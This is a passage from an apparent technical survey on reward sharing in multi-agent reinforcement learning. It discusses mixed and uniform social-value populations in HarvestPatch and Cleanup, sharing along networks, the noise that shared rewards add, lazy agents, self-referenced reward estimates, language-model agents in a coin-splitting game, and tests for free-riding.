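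The two cases differ in how much one agent's move changes the total. In the two-driver game, if either driver moves alone, the total rises sharply until the other moves too. In heavy traffic, drivers can move a few at a time, and if delays rise steadily with traffic, some small shift will reduce the total whenever the arrangement isn't optimal. Teams of 2 to 20 learning agents are closer to the two-driver case, so the reassuring result for traffic is a poor guide to them.

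Even in heavy traffic, the benefit depends on everyone sharing. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) reports that congestion is lowest when all vehicles choose routes altruistically, but that a partly altruistic population can cause more congestion than a wholly selfish one. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) found that the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic and disappears as the altruistic fraction approaches zero or one.

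## Choosing which agents share, and with whom

The simplest reward-sharing scheme gives every agent the same sharing weight and has each agent count all the others' rewards equally. A designer can instead give agents different weights, or have each agent count only some of the others' rewards, such as those of its neighbours on a network. These choices affect the total reward and can also determine which agents do the work and which benefit.

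### Uniform and mixed populations

In 2020, McKee and colleagues used the angle formula to compare populations with equal and unequal target angles. They trained populations of 30 agents on HarvestPatch and Cleanup. They drew five agents at random for each episode, so an agent's partners kept changing.

For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four with every target at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the agents' targets from normal distributions. They used five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°, with four populations for each combination. The table gives the average results at the end of training.

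| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
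| Mixed | 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

The collective returns appear to cover all 30 agents, not just the five in one episode, because dividing them by 30 gives figures close to McKee and colleagues' median returns for single agents. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If some fraction of the agents split all the reward evenly and the rest get nothing, the equality score equals that fraction.

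In HarvestPatch, the uniform 90° populations earned the highest total reward but had an equality score of 0.29. That is as unequal as a population in which about nine of the 30 agents split all the reward equally and the rest get nothing. McKee and colleagues found that most agents had specialised in supporting the group, while a few collected the apples that the others left.

The angle formula helps explain this. A 90° agent meets its target only when it has no reward and the others have some, which can't be true of every agent at once. If it collects the average of about 52 apples in a 1,000-step episode, it gains roughly 0.05 per step. With the penalty weight used in HarvestPatch, its penalty for an even split is about 0.16 per step, so it does better by leaving the apples, provided another agent picks them. A 75° agent meets its target when the others average 3.7 times its own reward,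 so it still has a reason to collect some apples.

In Cleanup, the mixed populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniform 90° populations and divided it far more evenly.

### What collective return hides

A group's total can rise while most of its members become poorer. The next table shows four possible outcomes for a group of five.

| Agents' base rewards | Collective return | Median | Equality | Worst-off agent |
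|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 0, 0, 0, 60, 60 | 120 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 122 | 30 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 | 1.00 | 5 |

The groups in the second and third rows have a higher collective return than the one in the first. But the median reward in the second row is 0, so most agents there earn nothing. In the third row, one agent might be cleaning the river while four pick apples, a problem that is visible in the worst-off agent's reward but not in the median. Equality isn't enough by itself either, because a group in which everyone is equally poor gets the maximum score. The selfish HarvestPatch populations scored 0.90 on equality.

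As a second test, McKee and colleagues compared the median return in mixed and uniform populations. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 across the mixed populations and 15.8 across the uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 in HarvestPatch and p = 0.020 in Cleanup).

Equality scores can be unreliable in games with fines. The Gini coefficient divides by the average reward, so it becomes unstable when that average is near zero, and it is hard to interpret when some agents lose reward overall. The Cleanup scores are therefore not very informative for populations that earned almost nothing. An evaluator should calculate equality both within episodes and from each agent's average over many episodes, because agents that take turns cleaning from one episode to the next will look unequal in every episode even if they earn the same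 in the long run.

A designer who wants equality can also train for it directly. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes a method that learns a shared reward model from scores for whole episodes, such as how equally the group divided its reward or how peaceful it was. Changing the score changes what the agents learn to do. The method is a proof of concept in one environment, so there is no evidence yet on how it compares with reward-sharing weights across different dilemmas.

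### How much the mixture itself contributed

The median results do not show that variety caused the improvement. McKee and colleagues compared all 80 mixed populations with all 12 uniform ones, and a third of the uniform populations had the 90° target that produced such unequal outcomes. They never trained a uniform population at 75°, which might have done as well as the mixed populations whose targets averaged 75°.

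The only average they tested in both forms was 45°. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9, but the mixed populations' returns had a standard deviation of 236.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In Cleanup, both kinds of population earned almost nothing.

If variety itself helped, populations with a wider spread of targets should also have done better. They did slightly better in HarvestPatch when the average target was high (p = 0.030), but the spread had no significant effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30). The spreads were all fairly narrow, so these tests could have missed a benefit from larger differences. But the average target clearly mattered more than the spread.

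Mixing could still plausibly help more in Cleanup than in HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch requires the same restraint from everyone, whereas Cleanup needs some agents at the river and others in the orchard. Agents with different preferences may find it easier to divide the work.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. McKee and colleagues picked one successful mixed population for each game, both with an average target of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In Cleanup, an agent with a target 10° higher than another's removed about 17 more units of pollution per episode. Agents with higher targets were also more likely to start cleaning while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which stopped the group from crowding into one patch and stripping it.

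Agents can also develop different preferences during training. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), each agent learns what proportion of its reward to give to the others, and the resulting orientation serves as its role. One agent might end up training on 0.6 of its own base reward plus 0.2 of each of two other agents' base rewards. The designer does not have to choose the mixture in advance, but the roles may still be unequal.

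### Varied agents as training partners

Mixed populations might also help train agents to cooperate with strangers. Du and colleagues say that a core challenge in developing such agents is exposing them to sufficiently diverse behaviour during training. Agents with different orientations could provide that variety.

Madhushani and colleagues tested this in two-player versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players walk around a map collecting green items, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, the proportions of green and red items they hold determine their payoffs.

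For each game they trained four agents with the weighted SVO formula, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. These agents learned clearly different strategies, collecting more green items as the angle rose, while four selfish agents trained together behaved much alike. The result was similar in Externality Mushrooms, where agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others, and those with low or negative angles ate mushrooms that benefit only the eater and even ones that destroy other mushrooms.

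Madhushani and colleagues then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as possible against them. Finally, they tested the new agent with unfamiliar partners, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and agents that copy their partner's last move. In the table, 1 means the best score of any agent tested and 0 the worst, averaged over the test scenarios.

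| Game | Trained with varied SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with varied partners gave a small advantage in the Stag Hunt. The new agent learned to hunt with partners that hunted and play safe with those that didn't, whereas an agent trained with selfish partners always played safe. In Chicken, the new agent learned to yield to defectors and exploit cooperators, but it scored lower because most of the test partners leaned towards defection.

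The selfish agent always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as the game's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would predict. With these payoffs, the thresholds in the weighted formula are α = 0.2 and 0.4, which correspond to angles of about 14° and 34°. All four training partners have angles outside that range, so two should always defect and two should always cooperate. A selfish agent does best by defecting against both kinds. To learn to cooperate, it would have needed partners that reward cooperation and retaliate against defection, and changing how much agents care about others doesn't by itself produce such partners.

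### Sharing along a graph

A relationship graph gives the designer finer control than one weight per agent. In *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022), the designer links agents in a graph and weights each link by how much one agent "cares about" another. An agent's training reward depends on these links, so the designer can have it count one partner's reward and ignore another's.

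*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) summarises a study that tried six networks of three agents and found that different networks led to different behaviour. But the study's tasks were purely cooperative, so no agent had a selfish reason to exploit those that cared about it.

Gao and Ventresca applied the idea to Harvest and Cleanup, using seven networks of five agents and further networks of 7, 9 and 20, with five random seeds. They added the base rewards of an agent's chosen neighbours to its own. In one version, an agent counted every neighbour. In another, it counted only neighbours that formed a triangle with it, and in a third, only those on the shortest path to the agent that lies on the most routes between others.

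When agents in Cleanup counted all their neighbours' rewards as part of their own, an agent with the most links became the main cleaner and earned the least. On the star network, the central agent spent all its effort on cleaning in all five runs. When agents counted only the rewards of members of their triangles, some members cleaned and others collected apples, while the agents outside the triangles did no cleaning and relied on the members' work. When every agent counted the best-placed agent's reward, that agent did almost no cleaning and earned the most.

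Part of the first result comes from adding the neighbours' rewards instead of averaging them. In a five-agent star, each agent gives every neighbour's reward the same weight as its own, so its own reward makes up a fifth of the total weight for the central agent and half for an outer agent. The best-connected agent is therefore also the most prosocial. An experiment that averaged over neighbours could separate the effect of an agent's position from that of its sharing weight.

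In Harvest, the most connected agents often learned to fire at those that took too many apples, at a cost to themselves. On the star network, the central agent learned this in only two of five runs. In the other three, the outer agents fired at one another to get more apples, and the collective return was the lowest of any network. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a prosocial central agent helped the whole star cooperate. An agent that hunts the stag gives its partners a selfish reason to join in, but one that cleans or leaves apples unpicked makes itself more profitable to exploit.

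### Learning how much to give each neighbour

A designer can have agents learn the weights instead of setting them by hand. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021), each agent divides its base reward between itself and its neighbours at every step. Its training reward is the part it keeps plus whatever its neighbours send it.

Suppose three agents stand in a line and earn rewards of 4, 0 and 2. The first gives 30% of its reward to the middle agent, the third gives 20% of its reward to the middle agent, and both keep the rest. The three agents then train on rewards of 2.8, 1.6 and 1.6, which still total 6.

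Each agent has two policies. One chooses the percentages of reward to share and learns to increase the whole group's return. The other chooses actions and learns to increase the agent's own reward after sharing. The two policies learn in alternation. To save computation, the update for the percentages leaves out how they will affect what the agents' action policies learn. But each action policy receives the incoming percentages as input, so it can respond to them directly.

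Yi and colleagues tested the method in a corridor with a goal worth 1 at each end and another in the middle. Two agents start on either side of the middle goal, and each step reduces an agent's reward by 0.01. The game ends as soon as anyone reaches a goal, so an agent that heads for the far goal on its own side risks getting nothing. Agents trained on their own rewards ended up both running for the middle goal, which only one can win, so each averaged about 0.5. Agents with learned sharing went to opposite ends, and each received nearly 1. Yi and colleagues also report better results than earlier methods in a larger grid game and a traffic task.

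The method assumes that an agent's immediate reward depends only on its own actions and those of its neighbours. This is a reasonable approximation for traffic lights at nearby junctions but a poor one for Cleanup, where an agent at the far end of the river affects everybody's apples.

The network can also affect cooperation without any reward sharing. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) studies 32 selfish learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on 300 randomly generated networks. Cooperation survived better when agents had few neighbours and the average path between agents was long. On networks with randomly placed links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of each possible link exceeded 20%, or about six neighbours per agent. An experimenter who restricts both play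 and sharing to neighbours therefore needs a selfish control group on the same network to separate the effect of sharing from that of the network.

Son and colleagues also let agents choose their partners, which encouraged mutual cooperation. But when agents knew who their partner was and could see only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Defectors used the information to find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents could see the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50% again. Agents that choose whom to share with would face a similar risk, though these experiments don't test it.

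### Agents with different rewards and abilities

Equal treatment can backfire when agents differ. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran Harvest with five agents that earned 0.5 per apple and five that earned 1.5. Two agents from different groups can pick the same number of apples and still receive very unequal rewards.

Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. With the angle formula, both groups fired equally often, but the high earners were hit more, which suggests that the low earners were targeting them. The formula gives any agent that has fallen behind a reason to target high earners.

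Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to measure each agent against its own range:

adjusted reward = (current running reward − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

An agent that earns 0.5 per apple and one that earns 1.5 get the same score when each is doing equally well by its own standards. The formula uses these scores only in the fairness penalty, so the agents' base rewards don't change. Demir and colleagues also gave agents different penalty weights and replaced global information about rewards with estimates that agents pass on when they can see one another.

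With all three changes, agents learned to cooperate faster than with the original formulas, both when they earned different amounts and when their actions had different effects. In Harvest, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners. The adjusted score can still make exploitation look like low ability, because the measured range also has a low maximum for an agent that others have kept away from the apples all episode.

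The plain linear mix never rewards an agent for harming others, but the same sharing weight can affect unequal agents differently. In Demir and colleagues' version of Coins, one agent earns 1.5 per coin and the other earns 0.5. The low earner loses 1 when the high earner takes its coin, and the high earner loses 3 when the low earner takes one of its coins. Counting only these immediate effects, the high earner stops gaining from the other's coins when its sharing weight is above 0.6, and the low earner when its own is above about 0.14. The high earner needs a larger weight because it gains more relative to the harm it causes. A designer can give both agents a weight above 0.6, or calculate each agent's threshold and share less overall.

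### Small, large and unequal groups

In a small group of similar agents, a uniform weight is the better starting point because it leaves only one number to tune, and because different weights can determine which agents do the work without making the outcome fair. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent at α = 0.3 exploits one at α = 0.5. Mixed weights are more promising for tasks that need different roles, such as Cleanup, but the designer should compare them with a uniform population that has the same average weight.

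In a large group, agents should share rewards with those their actions affect. If each agent affects only a few others, it can share with those few and keep a large part of its reward however many agents join, as the optimised transfers on a ring show. If everyone draws on one river or orchard, restricting sharing to a circle of neighbours gives the agents outside it an incentive to free-ride. The experiments give limited guidance on large groups because Gao and Ventresca's largest group had 20 agents, and McKee and colleagues' populations of 30 played only five at a time.

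For unequal groups, the evidence is clearest against penalising raw differences in reward. Collective return is also a poor guide, because it is highest when the agents that earn most per apple eat all the apples. It is better to report each agent type's returns separately and compare them with what that type earns in a selfish group, which shows whether any type has lost reward while others gained.

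## Training agents on a shared reward

Agents trained on a shared reward can learn poorly even when good equilibria exist, because they have to find those equilibria by trial and error. If an agent's actions barely affect the others, including their rewards in its own adds mostly noise.

### How much noise sharing adds

Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, one of which earns it 0.2 more per episode on average. Its base reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1, and neither action affects other agents. A selfish agent needs about 200 episodes with each action to distinguish the difference from chance (at two standard errors).

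With a sharing weight of α, the difference shrinks to 0.2 × (1 − α), while the others' rewards add their own variation. If all n agents' rewards vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, sharing multiplies the number of episodes by

1 + k²[1 + (n − 2)ρ]/(n − 1) + 2kρ, where k = α/(1 − α).

For a team reward this simplifies to n + n(n − 1)ρ. The table gives the episodes the agent needs with each action.

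| Agents | Sharing weight | Independent rewards | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 (team reward) | 400 | 600 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 250 | 525 |
| 5 | 0.8 (team reward) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 211 | 505 |
| 20 | 0.95 (team reward) | 4,000 | 42,000 |

At a fixed α, a larger group does no harm, because the random variation in the others' rewards averages out. A team reward needs many more episodes as the group grows, especially if good and bad episodes affect everyone at once. Negative correlation reduces the number needed, because one agent tends to do well when another does badly and the variation in their rewards partly cancels. At ρ = −0.2, a team of five needs only the original 200 episodes.

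A designer who controls the simulator can remove much of the correlated noise by comparing episodes that had the same luck. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) ran several complete games from each random seed and judged each game against the average of the others from that seed. If shared luck accounts for all of the 0.5 correlation in the example, the team of five needs 500 episodes with this comparison instead of 3,000.

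The noise that a shared reward adds is worth accepting when an agent's actions affect others. In Cleanup, a selfish agent's reward is less noisy, but it reflects almost none of the value of cleaning.

### Lazy agents and useful specialists

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a reward. A shared reward makes this harder because every agent receives the same amount, whoever earned it. This can produce a lazy agent. Suppose one of two agents has learned to collect 10 apples per episode, while the other is untrained. When the untrained agent tries to help, it collects 1 apple but gets in the way, so its partner collects 2 fewer. The total falls from 10 to 9, so the untrained agent learns to stand still, even if the pair could collect 16 with practice.

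An agent with a low base reward may be lazy, or it may be doing useful work that earns it no base reward. The full-time river cleaner that Willis and colleagues recorded picked no apples, just like an idle agent. To tell them apart, a designer can freeze all the policies, replace one agent with an inactive one, and measure the collective return again. If the return falls from 100 to 60, the agent was doing useful work. If it stays at 100, the agent may be lazy.

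The replacement test can mislead when agents depend on each other. Willis and colleagues report that in Clean Up, pollution falls only when at least two agents clean at once. With exactly two cleaners, removing either one stops the cleaning, so each appears responsible for nearly the whole harvest. With three, removing any one may change little, even though all three clean. It therefore helps to also replace agents in pairs and count how often each one cleans.

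Another check is to retrain only the suspect agent on the collective return, keeping the others frozen. If the collective return rises a lot, the agent had been leaving useful work undone. If it barely changes, the agent may contribute most by not interfering with the others, as can happen in a crowded Commons Harvest.

### Raising the sharing weight during training

One remedy is to let agents learn basic skills from their own rewards and share more of those rewards later. In the best-known example, from 2019, OpenAI trained teams of five agents to play Dota 2. The developers wanted the agents to end with a team reward, a "team spirit" of 1, but started training at a lower value.

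*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a small test of this choice, with skill rated on a scale where a simple scripted player scores 100. Below a rating of about 125, agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest. Settings of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was fastest at ratings of 150 and 175. The test covered only early training, and the developers expected a setting of 1 to be best later on. They also tried picking one of four values at random for each game and telling the agents which, but soon dropped this because it didn't seem to help.

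A later training run suggests that low sharing can add noise to rewards. The agents' skill fell when they began using a valuable item that drops when its owner dies. The original agents had encountered the item only after team spirit reached 1, or full sharing. The developers suspected that rewards became more variable because the item could pass between players. If so, full sharing would have reduced this variation, because one teammate's loss and another's gain cancel in the team's average.

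Dota 2 teammates have the same final goal, so they can learn selfishly at first with little risk. In a Stag Hunt, early experience can decide which equilibrium the agents reach, and selfish agents are more likely to settle on foraging, so a designer should start with a high sharing weight, or at least test one. In a social dilemma, agents may learn to defect while the sharing weight is still low, so a schedule that raises the weight has to end well past the threshold for cooperation.

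### Adding players gradually

Willis and colleagues had to change Clean Up so that they could start with one agent and add the others in stages. Pollution normally rises faster than one agent can remove it, so they scaled the growth of both pollution and apples to the number of players. While tuning the lone agent's training, they also capped pollution at the level where apples stop growing. Any cleaning then produced some apples, and the agent didn't have to clean for many steps before seeing a benefit.

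Starting with a small group can also help agents discover benefits they might miss in a large one. In Externality Mushrooms, a lone agent gets the full reward of 2 from eating a green mushroom, but an agent in a group of five gets only 0.4, less than the 1 it would get from a red one. An agent that starts alone therefore has an immediate reason to eat green mushrooms, and so may discover their delayed benefit.

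Willis and colleagues then raised sharing in small steps to reduce the risk that a sudden change of reward would erase learned skills. In Clean Up, one of the five runs still became unstable when agents kept very little of their own reward.

### Smoothing rewards over time

The fading running sum of rewards is most useful for inequity aversion, which has to compare agents that earn rewards at different times. In a linear mix, this smoothing does little to reduce random variation between episodes, but it can accidentally change the sharing weight. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the running sum keeps 90% of its value at each step. Over a long episode, each apple another agent collects then adds about 9.2 times as much to an agent's discounted return as it would without smoothing. If the designer smooths only the others' rewards, adding 0.1 times their mean gives them nearly as much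 weight as the agent's own reward. Mohamed and colleagues combine smoothed and unsmoothed rewards in this way, so their agents share more than small weights such as 0.01 suggest.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues (2026) removed the need for agents to see one another's rewards. During training, each agent receives the other agents' observations and actions, but only its own reward. It learns a model that predicts its reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies this model to the others' experiences to estimate the reward it would have received in their place, which Mohamed and colleagues call a self-referenced estimate.

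The estimate matches another agent's true reward only if both agents get the same reward for the same events and those events are visible and familiar. An agent that only cleans could forget what eating an apple looks like, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences to train on. The agents also ignore their estimates for the first 20,000 steps, while the model learns.

The estimate can enter training in two places. One is the reward: the agent adds a social term to its base reward and learns from the total. The other is the weight on each policy update. The agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that makes an action more likely if things went better than expected afterwards. What to expect comes from a critic, a network that predicts future reward. In the second method, an agent uses its own critic and reward model to score how things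 went for the others too:

update weight = own score + α × the others' mean score.

Suppose an agent cleans the river, its own score is −0.5, and the others' mean score is +1. A selfish agent would then clean less often. With α = 1, the weight is −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so the agent cleans more often, although its reward and its critic's predictions have not changed. This α differs from the sharing weight used elsewhere because the agent keeps its full score and adds α times the others' mean score.

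Mohamed and colleagues tested three preferences: inequity aversion, SVO, and benevolence, which adds the other agents' mean outcome to the agent's own. Some agents also used a look-ahead, which adds the critic's estimate of another agent's future earnings to the running sum of that agent's past earnings. The estimate needs scaling because it covers far more steps than the running sum, which decays quickly. With the discount and decay used above, steady earnings of 0.1 per step give a running sum of 1 and an estimate of 10, so the method multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

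### Results in three games

In Escape Room, five agents have up to five steps to get out. An agent loses 1 point of reward for pulling a lever, and if at least three pull it in the same step, each agent at the door receives 10. The highest possible total reward is 17. The other games were Clean Up with five agents and Commons Harvest with seven. Mohamed and colleagues tuned each method on three random seeds, then retrained it on eight new ones. The table shows the settings they chose for collective return.

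| Method | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimate in reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
| Benevolence, estimate in update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| SVO, true rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
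| SVO, estimate in update | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimate in update | 0.0 | 590 | 40 | 212 | 27 |
| Inequity aversion, estimate in reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Benevolence did best overall with the estimate in the update. Inequity aversion needed the estimate in the reward, where being ahead brings a penalty that the agent can learn to avoid. In the update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others', so the agent has no reason to stop being ahead. SVO had a different problem, because its update formula limits how heavily the others can count.

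In Escape Room, the look-ahead often got learning started. If nobody opens the door, no agent ever earns the 10 points, so the reward model can't learn their value to another agent. At every group size from 2 to 12, at least one self-referenced method reached the best total, but in groups of three or more only two or three of the 16 variants came within 10% of it. Benevolence in the update weakened as groups grew, because averaging over more agents dilutes the effect on any one of them, and it failed completely in groups of 12.

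The same three agents always stayed at the lever while the others escaped. To spread this role, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns and reduced the gains of agents that had been ahead. With this inequity aversion, the agents shared the lever role in all eight runs and even the lowest-earning agent gained 1.27 per episode, but the total fell to 13.1. The agents chose independently, each pulling the lever on the first step with a probability of 0.35, so exactly three pulled it only about 18% of the time. The record also had to stay off until the group was earning some reward, because using it from the start prevented cooperation.

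In Clean Up, true-reward benevolence split the group into agents that ate apples and agents that cleaned. The two agents with the lowest returns did 96% of the cleaning, so their returns were low because they were working, not idle. Inequity aversion with estimates and the look-ahead produced about 12% less than true-reward benevolence, but each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two with the lowest returns did 51% of the cleaning.

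That method also outperformed inequity aversion with true rewards, but this doesn't show that estimated rewards work better than true ones. The true-reward agents had no look-ahead, and adding look-ahead roughly doubled the self-referenced agents' return. A fair comparison would include look-ahead in both groups.

In Commons Harvest, agents with benevolence in the update earned twice the return of selfish agents and ate their apples at step 195 on average instead of step 46. But agents that rescaled their own reward, using no information about others, collected 302, so scaling could account for over 40% of the gain. True rewards still gave the highest totals, though under benevolence one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. The large negative totals come from agents hitting one another with a beam that takes 50 from the target's reward. These totals vary so much between runs that a few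 violent groups probably account for most of them.

Restricting each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window reversed part of the advice. In Clean Up, agents with benevolence in the update still collected about 1,280 apples, but memoryless agents with inequity aversion collected 111 without the look-ahead and none with it. Adding the look-ahead also reduced the total from 573 apples to none for agents with true rewards. The reward estimates remained accurate, but the critic failed because it had to value positions from windows onto unfamiliar parts of the map.

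### When agents value things differently

Self-referenced estimates become wrong when agents value the same things differently. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Clean Up by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. If one of those two agents eats ten apples, it earns 20, but an agent that values apples at 1 estimates that reward at 10.

The estimates still worked well. With benevolence in the update, the poorest agent earned 101 when agents estimated each other's rewards and 1 when they saw the true rewards. With inequity aversion in the reward and the look-ahead, it earned 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards. However, under every method, all the agents ate similar numbers of apples, so those that valued apples more ended with about twice the reward. Even agents that could see this difference in value did not act on it. The experiment therefore can't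 show how much harm the wrong estimates would do where the difference matters, for instance if some agents hated apples.

The method also leaves a practical obstacle, because during training agents must still reveal everything they see and do, even though they no longer need to reveal their rewards.

### Language-model agents

Experiments that train language models on partly shared rewards are hard to find. The closest is by Piche and colleagues, who trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on the full sum of two players' rewards.

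In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each round, both players get a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players send one message each and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. Their combined reward is highest when the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, which averages 50 per player per round. If both always claim all ten, the average is 27.5.

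Models trained on their own rewards ended at 27.5. They told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins. Models trained on the sum of their rewards reached 49.9. When Piche and colleagues paired the two kinds, the cooperative models earned 17.5 and the selfish ones 50.6. An agent that claims everything with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one would average 25 against a selfish partner, so the cooperative models gave away more than the game's basic conflict explains.

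Piche and colleagues' own remedy, Advantage Alignment, also adds the partner's score to the policy update, but the weight on that score is positive when the agent has been doing well and negative when it has been doing badly. This teaches agents to return good treatment and punish bad. These agents averaged 41.6 with one another. Against selfish agents they averaged 26.2, while the selfish agents earned 30.0. Across the study's games, two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. In a separate test with three seeds, comparing games from the same random seed raised the average from 27.0 to 41.3.

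Equal weighting shared much more reward than cooperation in Trust-and-Split requires. When a player with a losing hand claims coins, each coin adds 1 to its own reward and takes 10 from its partner's. Leaving the coins is therefore better at any sharing weight above 1/11 (about 0.09). But a weight of 0.1 would not have protected the cooperative models, because an agent with a weight above 1/11 leaves the coins even to a partner that never does the same.

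## Testing for free-riding

A group trained on a shared reward can do well together and still lose badly to one agent that doesn't share, as the cooperative language models did in Trust-and-Split. Training curves don't show this weakness because every agent in training shares. To test for it, the designer has to add selfish learners and see which agents benefit.

### Adding selfish learners one at a time

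The test starts with a trained group of prosocial agents. The designer replaces one of them with a new agent that learns only from its own base reward, and trains it until its return levels off. The designer then records the new agent's base reward separately from that of the prosocial agents, replaces a second agent, and so on.

The prosocial agents can stay frozen or keep training during the test. Freezing them measures how much a selfish learner can take from the finished policies. If they keep training, the test also shows whether they learn to defend themselves. Their sharing weights stay fixed in both versions, since agents that can change those weights need a separate test.

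A high reward for the newcomer doesn't prove that it is free-riding. In Cleanup, even a prosocial newcomer might settle in the orchard because the others already clean the river. The designer should therefore repeat the test with a newcomer that has the group's own sharing weight. The extra reward that the selfish newcomer earns over this control is its gain from not sharing. Training an all-selfish group as well would show whether the prosocial agents would have been better off without sharing.

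When the other agents are frozen, the test resembles a Schelling diagram, except that the newcomer learns its own best response instead of following a ready-made defecting policy.

The public-goods game shows why the designer should add more than one newcomer. Suppose five agents have 1 unit each and the fund doubles whatever they put in. Agents that keep less than 40% of their own reward contribute everything, whatever the others do, and selfish agents contribute nothing. The table shows how much each agent gains or loses in base reward.

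| Selfish agents | Each contributor | Each selfish agent | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | – | +5 |
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +4 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +3 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +2 |
| 4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 0 |

With one or two selfish agents, the contributors still do better than they would in a wholly selfish group. With three, they do worse, although the group's total is still positive. Testing with only one selfish newcomer would not reveal this change.

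### One prosocial agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent at α = 0.5 always cooperates, so a selfish partner learns to defect. The prosocial agent then gets a base reward of 0, and its partner gets 5.

More training doesn't help the prosocial agent, because cooperating maximises the reward it learns from. Its own payoff is less than the 1 it would have earned in a pair of selfish agents.

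Lowering the sharing weight doesn't solve the problem either. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds starts cooperating with defectors at a lower weight than with cooperators, so no fixed weight makes it cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the 6, 5, 2, 0 version, however, the thresholds come in the opposite order, and α = 0.25 does both. After sharing, the agent gets 5 by cooperating with a cooperator and 4.5 by defecting, while against a defector it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A selfish partner still defects, but both agents then earn 2, so neither is exploited.

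Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that in a Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent can gain even if it is the only one sharing rewards. A good result in that game is therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would fare in a social dilemma.

### Free-riding among agents that all share

Free-riding can also occur without a selfish newcomer, as in the Chicken game that arises when both agents have α = 0.3. The base rewards are again 0 and 5. Raising both weights above 0.4 makes both agents cooperate, whereas raising the prosocial agent's weight has no effect on a selfish partner.

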